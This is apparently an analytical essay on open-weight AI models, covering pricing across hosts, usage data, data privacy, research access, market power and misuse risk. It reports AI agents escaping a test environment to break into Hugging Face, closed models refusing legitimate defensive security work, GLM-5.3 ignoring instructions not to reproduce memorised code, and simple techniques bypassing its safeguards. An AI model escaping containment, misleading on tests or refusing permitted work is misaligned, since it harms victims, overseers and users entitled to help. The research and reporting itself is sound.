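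Hosts of the same open model can differ in price, speed and accuracy. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent identical test questions to competing hosts of six open models. Prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8. More expensive hosts were consistently faster but no more accurate. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B got between 40% and 75% right depending on the host. That test was small, so some of the spread is chance, but in larger tests one host's copy of the model also did nearly as well as others on general knowledge and far worse on problems with several steps. Hosts quantise weights differently and use different kernels, and their advertised quantisation level did not reliably predict accuracy.

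Customers can save money by testing hosts. In the median case, the most expensive host cost twice as much as the cheapest reliable host with accuracy within five percentage points of the best. But customers have to keep testing, because the best choice can change quickly. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements after 13 days, it had changed in 4 of 17 cases, mostly because hosts had become available, limited requests or left the market.

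Licences can also weaken the competition. Moonshot AI has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from services based on Kimi K3, according to a Reuters report cited in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026). A host that gives up 30% of its revenue has to charge 43% more to cover the same costs.

### How much people use open models

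Several companies publish figures on open-weight use, and all of them have a commercial interest in the subject. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers the company's own traffic. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports figures from Vercel, which runs a similar gateway for software developers. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from the data company Databricks, which says its index draws on thousands of businesses that use its gateway. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) covers businesses more widely, but the firm is an investor in Anthropic.

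| Source of the figures | Earlier share of use | Latest share of use | Latest share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter data | – | 21% (May to September 2025) | 4% |
| OpenRouter | 31% (early December 2025) | 78% (late November 2026) | Just over 25% |
| Vercel, reported by Gillin | 7% (December 2025) | 56% (August 2026) | – |
| Databricks, reported by Blake | 7% (July 2026) | 31% (November 2026) | – |
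| Menlo Ventures | 11% (2025) | 19% (2026) | 4% |

Open-weight use has grown fast, but the measured level depends heavily on whose customers are in the sample. People who use a gateway such as OpenRouter have already chosen a service that makes switching between models easy. OpenRouter's data also leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run models on their own servers.

Open models also look more important when their use is measured in tokens rather than spending. On OpenRouter, tokens from closed models now cost roughly ten times as much, on average, as tokens from open models. Agents send 79% of the tokens, and they reread instructions, files and earlier results at every step. In October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. A company that moves one agent to an open model can therefore shift a huge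 number of tokens without shifting much of its spending.

Low prices alone had not produced this growth before. In *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter's data, models that were 10% cheaper were used only 0.5–0.7% more. That figure compares different models, so it doesn't show how use changes when a single model's price falls, but it suggests that customers wanted more than a low price. OpenRouter attributes the later growth to open models becoming good enough to work as agents.

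So far, closed developers have kept growing too. Their share of what businesses spend on using AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year, according to Menlo Ventures. The payments company Ramp found that the share of its AI-buying customers paying for platforms that host open models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July 2026. Ramp's lead economist wrote that this had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic, as Nolan reports. Open models may still have held back closed developers' prices, but these figures can't show by how much.

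### Savings that customers didn't take

Nagle and Yue also tried to estimate how much money customers could have saved by switching. For each week of summer 2025, they looked for closed models that had a cheaper open alternative with a higher benchmark score. Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions, 75% to 67%, at about a tenth of the price, yet far more people used GPT-4.1. Nagle and Yue then calculated what customers would have paid if all users of such closed models had switched. Total spending fell by 57–80%, depending on the benchmark and on how they picked the replacement. They applied the median to an estimate of the whole market:

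unrealised savings ≈ 70.6% × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion in 2025

The $24.8 billion is a rough extrapolation, because OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market. The estimate also uses only benchmark scores and prices to judge whether two models are interchangeable. A bank might stay with GPT-4.1 because its lawyers have approved the contract, because it distrusts Chinese models, or because rewriting and retesting its software would cost more than it saved. Nagle and Yue accept this, and interpret the sum as the value customers implicitly place on such considerations. Nagle is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

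They also estimated that if open models had not existed and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, customers would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more, or only 1.0–3.5% of spending. The share is small because relatively few people used open models and closed developers also sold cheap small models. This estimate is a better guide to what open models saved customers in 2025, although it leaves out private use, fine-tuning and any pressure on closed models' prices. The figure for 2026 should be much higher, given how much use has grown.

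### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Its other models stayed online.

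The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and said the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after the government relaxed the controls.

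Customers could go back to an older Claude model or switch to another closed developer, but some tried open models. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos*, a post by the coding-tool company Kilo, reports that the open-weight MiniMax M3 was the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter after the news broke. Kilo sells access to these models, so it had a reason to publicise the change.

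OpenRouter's customers used 25 trillion tokens from Chinese models in the last week of June, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. That was more than twice as many as at the end of May and 78% more than they used from American models. The withdrawal can't explain all of this growth, because Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2 in the same month and Chinese models had already overtaken American ones in several weeks since February. The Chinese models also cost about a twentieth as much as Anthropic's latest models. Nikkei Asia reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved to GLM and Kimi mainly because of rising fees. Its chief executive said that this and other steps had cut its AI spending nearly in half.

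Fable had been on sale for only about three days when this happened, so few companies can have built much on it. If the government had ordered Anthropic to withdraw a model that had been in use for a year, customers would have had to retest and perhaps rewrite their software at short notice.

With an open-weight model, an order to the developer would not have affected copies already on customers' machines. Customers who used the model through a foreign host could probably have continued too. But open weights protect customers only from losing a particular model. A government can still forbid companies to use certain weights, and a downloaded model falls behind as competing models improve. Nikkei Asia points out that Chinese developers may stop offering their models to outsiders, which would leave users with only the versions they already had.

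### Adapting a model to a language or a job

Someone with a model's weights can change anything about it, including the list of tokens it reads and writes. This is especially useful for languages that general models handle badly.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions Thai as a language for which developers have adapted an open model. In 2023, Pipatanakul and colleagues built a Thai model called Typhoon from a 7-billion-parameter model by Mistral. There was too little Thai text to train a good model from scratch, so they continued Mistral's pre-training, which let Typhoon keep what the original had learned from other languages. They also added Thai tokens to its vocabulary. Typhoon represents Thai text 2.62 times as efficiently as GPT-3.5, so it needs only about 38% as many tokens, and therefore steps, to write the same passage.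 In the developers' own tests, it matched GPT-3.5 in Thai. A GPT-3.5 customer could have fine-tuned that model on Thai text through OpenAI's API but could not have changed its vocabulary.

This approach still needs a fair amount of text, and Thai has tens of millions of speakers. Models for smaller languages may depend on recordings that the speakers don't want to give away. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that supplied them.

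Companies adapt open models to compete with the developers of closed ones. Thomson Reuters built an in-house model from Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a job for which it previously used Claude. The legal software company Harvey, which used to customise models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, post-trained Kimi K3 on legal work. Neither company had to pay for pre-training. According to Nolan, Harvey says its model beats the original K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, but Harvey sells the product, so independent tests would be more convincing.

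Kapoor and colleagues write that open release has a disadvantage for the original developer, which usually doesn't see how people use the model on their own machines. The developer of a closed model can see this and learn from users' complaints and corrections. Improvements that users make to their own versions of an open model also don't automatically make it into the next base model.

### Keeping data on site

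A user who runs a model locally doesn't have to send any data to its developer. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, runs Apertus on its own systems to translate sensitive government documents. The larger Apertus model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it fits in the memory of a single B200 GPU.

Closed developers have a safety reason to keep customers' data, apart from any use in advertising or training. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. In its June statement, Anthropic acknowledged that this hurts its relations with customers. A law firm or hospital that isn't allowed to let a supplier store its files for that long can't use Fable for them, however well Anthropic protects the data.

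Using an open model through a host doesn't guarantee privacy, because the host can read the requests. An organisation that runs its own server has to protect it from intruders, and a large cloud company may be better at this. The privacy benefit is therefore greatest for models small enough to run on machines the user already controls and knows how to secure.

### Research that needs the weights

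An API usually returns only text. Researchers who want to know how a model produced that text need to see its activations, the intermediate numbers each layer passes to the next, and often need to change them to see what happens. They can do this freely only if they have the weights.

A common method is to look for a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery. Researchers record the activations at one layer while the model gives flattering answers and again while it gives neutral ones. They then subtract the averages:

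v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Adding a multiple of v to the activations should make the model flatter more, and removing the part of the activations that points along v should make it flatter less. If both happen, v probably has a causal role in the flattery.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues used this method in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure programs, could make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Soligo and colleagues reproduced this in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using nine rank-1 LoRA adapters. They then extracted a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned model and found that removing it from others, trained on different data or with larger adapters, made them give far fewer harmful answers.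 Different kinds of bad training therefore seem to produce much the same change inside the model, which gives safety researchers something specific to look for.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to malice, flattery and making things up, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Before training, Chen and colleagues could use the directions to predict which training examples would push a model towards a trait. They also reduced unwanted changes by steering the activations during fine-tuning. Both experiments required access to the model's internals, which outside researchers rarely get with a closed model.

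Kapoor and colleagues give two more reasons why researchers want weights. Developers of closed models regularly retire them, and nobody can then repeat an experiment on a retired model. Their safeguards also block some legitimate studies, such as simulations of abusive behaviour online. (The same problem arises in defensive security, where closed models have refused to analyse an attack.)

Researchers use open models widely. In 44% of the 2026 papers that used a single family of language models, that family was open-weight, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Qwen appeared in 22% of these papers, Google's Gemma in 1.9% and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7%. Not all of these projects needed the weights, since some researchers probably chose an open model because it was cheap.

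Researchers can't tell from the weights alone where a trait came from. Soligo and colleagues found a direction for misalignment in Qwen's activations, but they couldn't trace it to particular training documents because Alibaba hasn't published the training data. Researchers also need that data to tell whether a model repeats a bias in its training text or makes it stronger, so they have to use a model like OLMo, whose training data is public. Results from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters also may not hold for the largest models. K3's weights are public, but a university group has to rent at least eight B300s to examine its activations.

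### Who gains power

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in *Democratising AI* (2023), distinguish four meanings of the phrase: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing its profits more widely, and giving more people a say in how it is governed. Open weights help with use and development. They do less to share profits, much of which may go to hosts and chip makers, and they do not automatically give people a say in governance. Meta alone decides whether to publish its models, for example, and people who might suffer from misuse have no vote. Seger and colleagues argue that widening access is not the same as democratising AI, and that shared governance matters most because a society can use it to settle conflicts between the other goals.

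Kapoor and colleagues argue more convincingly that openness lets users decide what counts as acceptable model behaviour. The developer of a closed model makes that decision for everyone who uses it, and this power becomes considerable as more people get information through AI. Some users of open models will choose behaviour that most people would consider unacceptable.

Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy) that dissidents can't safely use closed models. The developer can read their requests, a government can demand the developer's records, and spies or employees can steal them. Paying for a closed model also usually requires a credit card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments don't have. Gladstein says the foundation has worked with dozens of activists,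 who have used AI assistants to build tools to organise protests and help the families of jailed dissidents.

His argument about privacy applies only to models that run locally, and he admits that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants that activists need. A dissident with a good laptop can do more, but the strongest models need a host. Governments can use the same weights. A police force with a data centre can run thousands of copies of K3 to search messages, while an activist may not be able to run one. Open weights are better for the activist than having no private AI, but they don't necessarily narrow the gap with the state.

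Critics of the case for openness can argue more generally that if everyone has the weights, the advantage goes to whoever has the chips. The owners of large clusters can serve more customers, run more experiments and train the next model. Nvidia sells most of the accelerators and also develops its own open models. In September 2026 it bought Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open models, for nearly $13 billion, Gillin reports. Anyone can copy the files to another site, but Nvidia could still influence which models people find first and which chips run them most easily.

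Spending has also become more concentrated during the boom in open models. Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection warns in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) that three providers supply 88% of American businesses' API use, a figure from Menlo Ventures' 2025 survey. Menlo Ventures' latest figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google add up to 95% of business spending on APIs, up from 88% a year earlier.

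But a company that controls chips has less power over users than one that controls a closed model. OpenRouter counted 131 hosts and other providers in 2026, up from 78 a year earlier. If one of them refuses a customer or raises its price, the customer can use the same open model elsewhere. No single host can change how everyone's copy of K3 behaves. Open release therefore spreads control over existing models quite widely, but the few organisations that can train future models will still control those.

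### Many products, few base models

People who adapt open models increasingly start from the same few models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that 70% of new adaptations in February 2026 started from Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023, while the EU's share fell from a peak of 58% in January 2024 to 4%. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that downloads had been spreading across more models and developers for years but began to concentrate again in 2025, with DeepSeek and Qwen accounting for 14% of recent downloads.

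Products that share a base model are more likely to fail together. Suppose 100 products each have a 1% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. If they use independent models, an average of one product fails per year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all share a base model and the flaw is in that model, the average is still one failure per year, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail at once. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected computers worldwide because so many relied on similar processors.

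In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training with random rewards, given regardless of whether answers were correct, raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points but often failed to help Llama or OLMo models. A researcher who tested a new training method only on Qwen, the most popular open model family in research, could therefore have mistaken a peculiarity of Qwen for a general improvement.

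Closed models create the same risk, perhaps to a greater degree, because thousands of products may call exactly the same model. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to reduce this risk, since users can modify them in different ways. The size of the reduction depends on how much users change the model. A small LoRA adapter leaves all of the original weights in place, so many of their flaws probably remain.

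Fixes to an open base model also spread slowly, and some companies will never adopt them. When Alibaba corrects a fault in Qwen, each company that built on the old version has to notice the fix, download the new weights, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result.

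## Misuse, defence and the risk that release adds

Slow fixes are a bigger problem when the fault is that a model helps people break into computers or make weapons. A developer can respond to misuse of a closed model in several ways that are impossible once it has published the weights.

### Protections a developer loses

Anthropic automatically screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and can close the accounts involved, as newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes. Neither measure works on a downloaded model.

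| Protection | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can study requests for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Filtering | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | The user can leave the filter out |
| Bans | The developer can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Updates | A correction reaches every customer at once | Each user decides whether to install it |
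| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

When Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it had built three layers of protection, according to *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强* in 证券时报, a Chinese financial newspaper. Software around the API blocks abusive requests, a second layer checks the purpose of a task while the model works on it, and the model itself is trained to refuse dangerous requests. Zhipu acknowledged that only the training would still offer protection once the weights were public, but people who have the weights can remove trained-in refusals. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Zhipu planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, a restriction it can enforce only on its own service.

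Hosting companies can restore some of the lost protection. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these companies know which models they run, so developers could arrange with them to watch for misuse. Someone intent on misuse could still rent a server and run the model privately, which costs more but is not prohibitively expensive.

Closed models can also be misused. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and notified the victims. If the group had used a downloaded model, nobody could have cut off its access, and the public might never have learned that AI was involved.

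### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

A model that can help with an attack doesn't necessarily make the attack more likely, because the attacker might have managed with a search engine or another model. Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The risk that release adds is the difference between the harm that occurs when a model's weights are released and the harm that would occur if they were not. Nobody can observe both, so "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes six steps for estimating the difference. The table follows the paper's early 2024 analysis of one threat, hackers who use an open model to find flaws in software.

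| Step | What the analyst does | Answer for software flaws in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat identification | States who would attack, how, and with what resources | Individuals, small groups or states use a model to search programs for flaws |
| 2. Existing risk | Estimates the danger without open models | Already substantial, because attackers have long had automated search tools and need to find only one flaw |
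| 3. Existing defences | Lists the protection already in place | Several layers of security, companies' own searches for flaws, and rewards for people who report them |
| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Looks for harm that open models add | No known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open model |
| 5. Ease of defence | Considers how defenders could adapt | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
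| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | States what could overturn the result | Defenders must keep getting the best tools and invest in using them, and better models must not shift the balance towards attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. That was reasonable at the time, because models were poor at this kind of work. But their fourth answer, on the evidence of marginal risk, was bound to become outdated as models improved, and their sixth step, on uncertainty and assumptions, shows how much the conclusion relied on defenders keeping up.

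They also used the steps to check seven published studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. None of the six was enough to show that open models had increased the danger, though that doesn't mean the studies were wrong. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework gives no way to weigh the risk of a release against its benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

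### Small increments add up

The result also depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with a search engine, a strong new open model may add a great deal of risk. Compared with another open model from the month before, it may add almost none. A developer that always chooses the second comparison can justify each release in turn, even if the total risk becomes large. If R₀ is the expected harm before the first release and Rₙ the expected harm after n releases, then

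(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀

Suppose every release raises expected harm by 4%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model makes little difference, but after eighteen releases expected harm has doubled.

This objection is less useful as advice to a single developer. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, a developer that holds back delays the harm by a few weeks and loses the benefits of release. Defences also improve between releases, so the harm may not rise with each one. However, a government that makes rules for all developers can affect the total harm from their releases, so it should probably compare new models with those available on a fixed date as well as with the latest rival.

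### GLM-5.3 and cyberattacks

Among the dangers that people can measure, open models have recently improved most at cyberattacks. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results on three hacking benchmarks. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks that test whether a model can find known flaws in software. ExploitGym tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks, and the table shows how many of 869 tasks each model solved under each of two time limits. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a complete attack in 41 tasks.

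| Model | Weights | CyberGym | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 84.5% | 105 | 130 | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 77.2% | 29 | 39 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 80.0% | 36 | 70 | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 78.1% | 80 | 120 | 40.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 83.8% | 181 | 247 | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 216 | 293 | 76.5% |

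The Fable row is uncertain because eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) credits the same CyberGym and ExploitBench scores to Claude Mythos 5.

The six models are about equally good at finding known flaws, but not at exploiting them. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 15% of the ExploitGym tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34%. GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many as GLM-5.2, released just two months earlier. Zhipu says this skill improved faster than it expected with more post-training, so a developer may not know in advance how dangerous its next model will be.

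Part of GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 comes from speed. Zhipu set the time limits using each model's usual output rate, 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3. At those rates, GLM-5.3 could write about 830,000 tokens in two hours, roughly what K3 could write in six. With similar amounts of text, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and K3 solved 70, a smaller difference than when both had the same amount of time. Speed is still an advantage to an attacker, and it also affects what an attack costs.

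### What outside testers found

Several organisations have since tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, compares it with the company's own Claude Mythos Preview. 证券时报 reports that GLM-5.3 completed a full attack on ExploitBench in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. With samples of this size, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. The researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser, and confirmed in an isolated environment that a full attack worked.

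In the American and British government tests in July, by contrast, Kimi K3 had completed no ExploitBench attacks. CAISI said those results were preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks, and its set-up may have differed from Anthropic's. But it seems clear that within a few months the best open models went from failing at complete attacks to sometimes succeeding.

Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the test, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit too.

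Anthropic sells models that compete with Zhipu's, so its report needs support from other sources. Two other assessments provide some. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as Fasano and colleagues note. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own tests on 30 October, which found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) in 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site.

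The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used one compromised application to reach internal services, moved between machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. It failed the other ten completely, so an attacker couldn't rely on it to work without help.

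Irregular also found a reason to doubt some high scores. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Code memorised during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that has memorised the original program can identify the altered part, but this doesn't help it find flaws in software it has never seen. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even after the researchers told it not to. Closed models have also relied on memorisation in such tests. CyberGym could have a similar weakness, since its flaws are already known. Memorisation can't explain the new browser flaws in Anthropic's report, though.

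These results change the answer to the fourth step of the framework. In 2024, an open model gave a hacker little that other tools didn't. By late 2026, GLM-5.3 could carry out some attacks that earlier open models couldn't, and a hacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI had blocked could download it. It is still six to seven months behind the best closed models on Barry's index, but that matters little to an attacker who can't use those models. However, the tests measure the model's ability, not how many more attacks its release has caused.

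### Evidence on biological weapons

Researchers can't test a biological weapon from start to finish, as they can a cyberattack on isolated machines, so they measure knowledge and practical laboratory skill. Two studies from early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, found that language models gave people little more access to the relevant information than the internet did. Kapoor and colleagues add that information may not be the main obstacle, and that later stages of an attack may be better places to intervene.

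OpenAI ran a more demanding test before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. Even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. It was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI took these results as a reason to release the models.

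The comparison with o3 was reassuring in 2025, but it doesn't cover the open models of 2026. Kimi K2.5 has passed o3 on Epoch AI's general index, and CAISI rated DeepSeek-V4-Pro level with GPT-5 in general ability. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology as a precaution. This doesn't prove that V4-Pro is dangerous, because a model can be strong in general and weak in biology, but the gpt-oss study isn't grounds for dismissing the risk. The study also illustrates the problem of small increments, because each later developer could compare its model with a slightly stronger set of existing ones.

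The best evidence about practical skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and attempted tasks that stand in for work with viruses. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The group with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), but none of the differences was statistically significant.

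This suggests that written advice doesn't easily replace hands-on laboratory practice. But only about nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks, so the trial could not have detected a modest effect. It also used models from mid-2025 and didn't measure the effect on trained biologists, who might have most of the practical skills and need help with only one step.

Some open models also have weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do, and that people who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards. How much this matters depends on whether the answers would help someone do something they couldn't already do. The biological risk of current open models is therefore much less certain than the cyber risk. It could be close to zero for novices, but a single successful biological attack could do far more harm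 than any cyberattack so far.

### Harm that has already occurred

The clearest harm from open models is sexual imagery that people make of others without their consent. Photo-editing software could already produce it, and a single bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to generate more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added considerable risk. Users can adapt an image model to depict a particular person, and once someone has shared the adapted version, others can use it with little skill. The models are small enough to run on a phone or a laptop, so the cost of hardware is no barrier. By 2024, such imagery had already harmed people in several cases.

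Kapoor and colleagues also consider the defences poor. Nobody can recall the image models already in circulation, so they recommend acting against the distribution of versions made specifically for abuse and against the images themselves. Social media companies can remove known images, but people can move to smaller platforms or encrypted messages.

The problem has grown since then. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. This figure doesn't show how many came from open models. Closed models can cause similar harm. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people on X. X restricted the feature after governments objected, but the developer of an open image model could not have restricted copies on other people's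 computers.

Confirmed cyberattacks that used open models are harder to find. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a malicious program called LameHug, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian state hacking group APT28. On infected computers, the program sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's API and ran the commands that came back. These mostly collected information and copied documents, which experienced hackers could easily have programmed themselves, so the model probably added very little to the attack. The hackers also accessed the model through a host, which could have cut them off.

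A month later, the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used gpt-oss, but it turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. Such mistakes are a reason for caution about early reports, but the small number of confirmed cases is not very reassuring either. Anthropic could describe the attack by the Chinese group because it had records of the group's requests. When hackers run a model privately, investigators usually have only the results of the attack, and the code doesn't include a record of which model generated it.

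### The breach at Hugging Face

The security case for open models is that defenders can use them too, and an incident in the summer of 2026 supported it. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face wanted AI help with the breach, but American models declined to give it, so the company used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

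The refusals occur because an attacker might make the same requests as a security team. To investigate a breach, the team has to examine malicious code, work out what it does and sometimes reproduce the attack. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that searching for flaws is not in itself misuse, so a developer has to guess the purpose of each request. Making a filter stricter blocks more attackers but also turns away more defenders. An organisation that runs an open model avoids the filter and can also keep stolen passwords and internal records on its own machines while it investigates.

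Developers of closed models can give vetted organisations access with fewer restrictions, which weakens the incident as an argument against closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of writing exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A security team that already had this access would not have had Hugging Face's problem, but a company that has to apply during a breach loses time. Small companies and those outside the US may find it hard to get access at all.

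Keeping weights private didn't protect Hugging Face, because the intruders were a closed developer's own agents. The incident shows that closed models carry risks too, but it doesn't show that criminals with open models would be less dangerous.

### Who can act faster

Both sides of the dispute can point to many defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted organisations given early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before similar abilities became widely available. According to 证券时报, Zhipu said in September that 100 security companies had built GLM models into their products and work. Zhipu also offers OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, and *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) suggests that an open model could make such scans cheaper. Zhipu benefits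 commercially from that argument, as Anthropic does from concern about open models.

Finding a flaw is only the beginning for a defender. Someone has to write a correction, and every user has to install it. If defenders get a new ability before attackers do, the period in which an unprotected user is exposed is roughly

exposure = time to find, fix and install − head start

Suppose a flaw takes one month to find and fix, and attackers get an equally capable open model four months after the defenders. A browser that updates itself within days will be patched before attackers have the model, but a hospital that takes nine months to update its equipment will be exposed for six months. The lag between closed and open models therefore helps only the defenders who install fixes before it ends. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, which would be long enough to update most browsers but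 few hospitals' equipment.

If a developer publishes the weights of its most capable model straight away, defenders get no head start. Attackers need only one unfixed flaw, so defenders have to fix them all. But defenders can examine their own source code and records, which attackers usually can't see, and one fix can protect millions of users. Models that write and test fixes could also shorten the time it takes to repair flaws. Better models may therefore favour defenders in the long run, even if they favour attackers in the first months after a release.

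### Whether biology is different

In July 2026, a group of technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. In a response published by Anthropic, Amodei agreed with much of it but disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and biology is his main example. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

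The covid vaccines support part of this argument. Regulators authorised the first of them within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence, but making and delivering billions of doses took much longer. Software companies can send a correction to every user overnight, but even if AI designed a vaccine in a day, people would still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade others to take it.

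The argument is weaker in what it assumes about the attacker. The trial with novices found that models gave no clear benefit in laboratory work, and an attacker also has to obtain materials without attracting attention. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests, and that defence works regardless of who has a model's weights. Amodei himself presents the asymmetry as a worry that tests should settle, not as an established fact.

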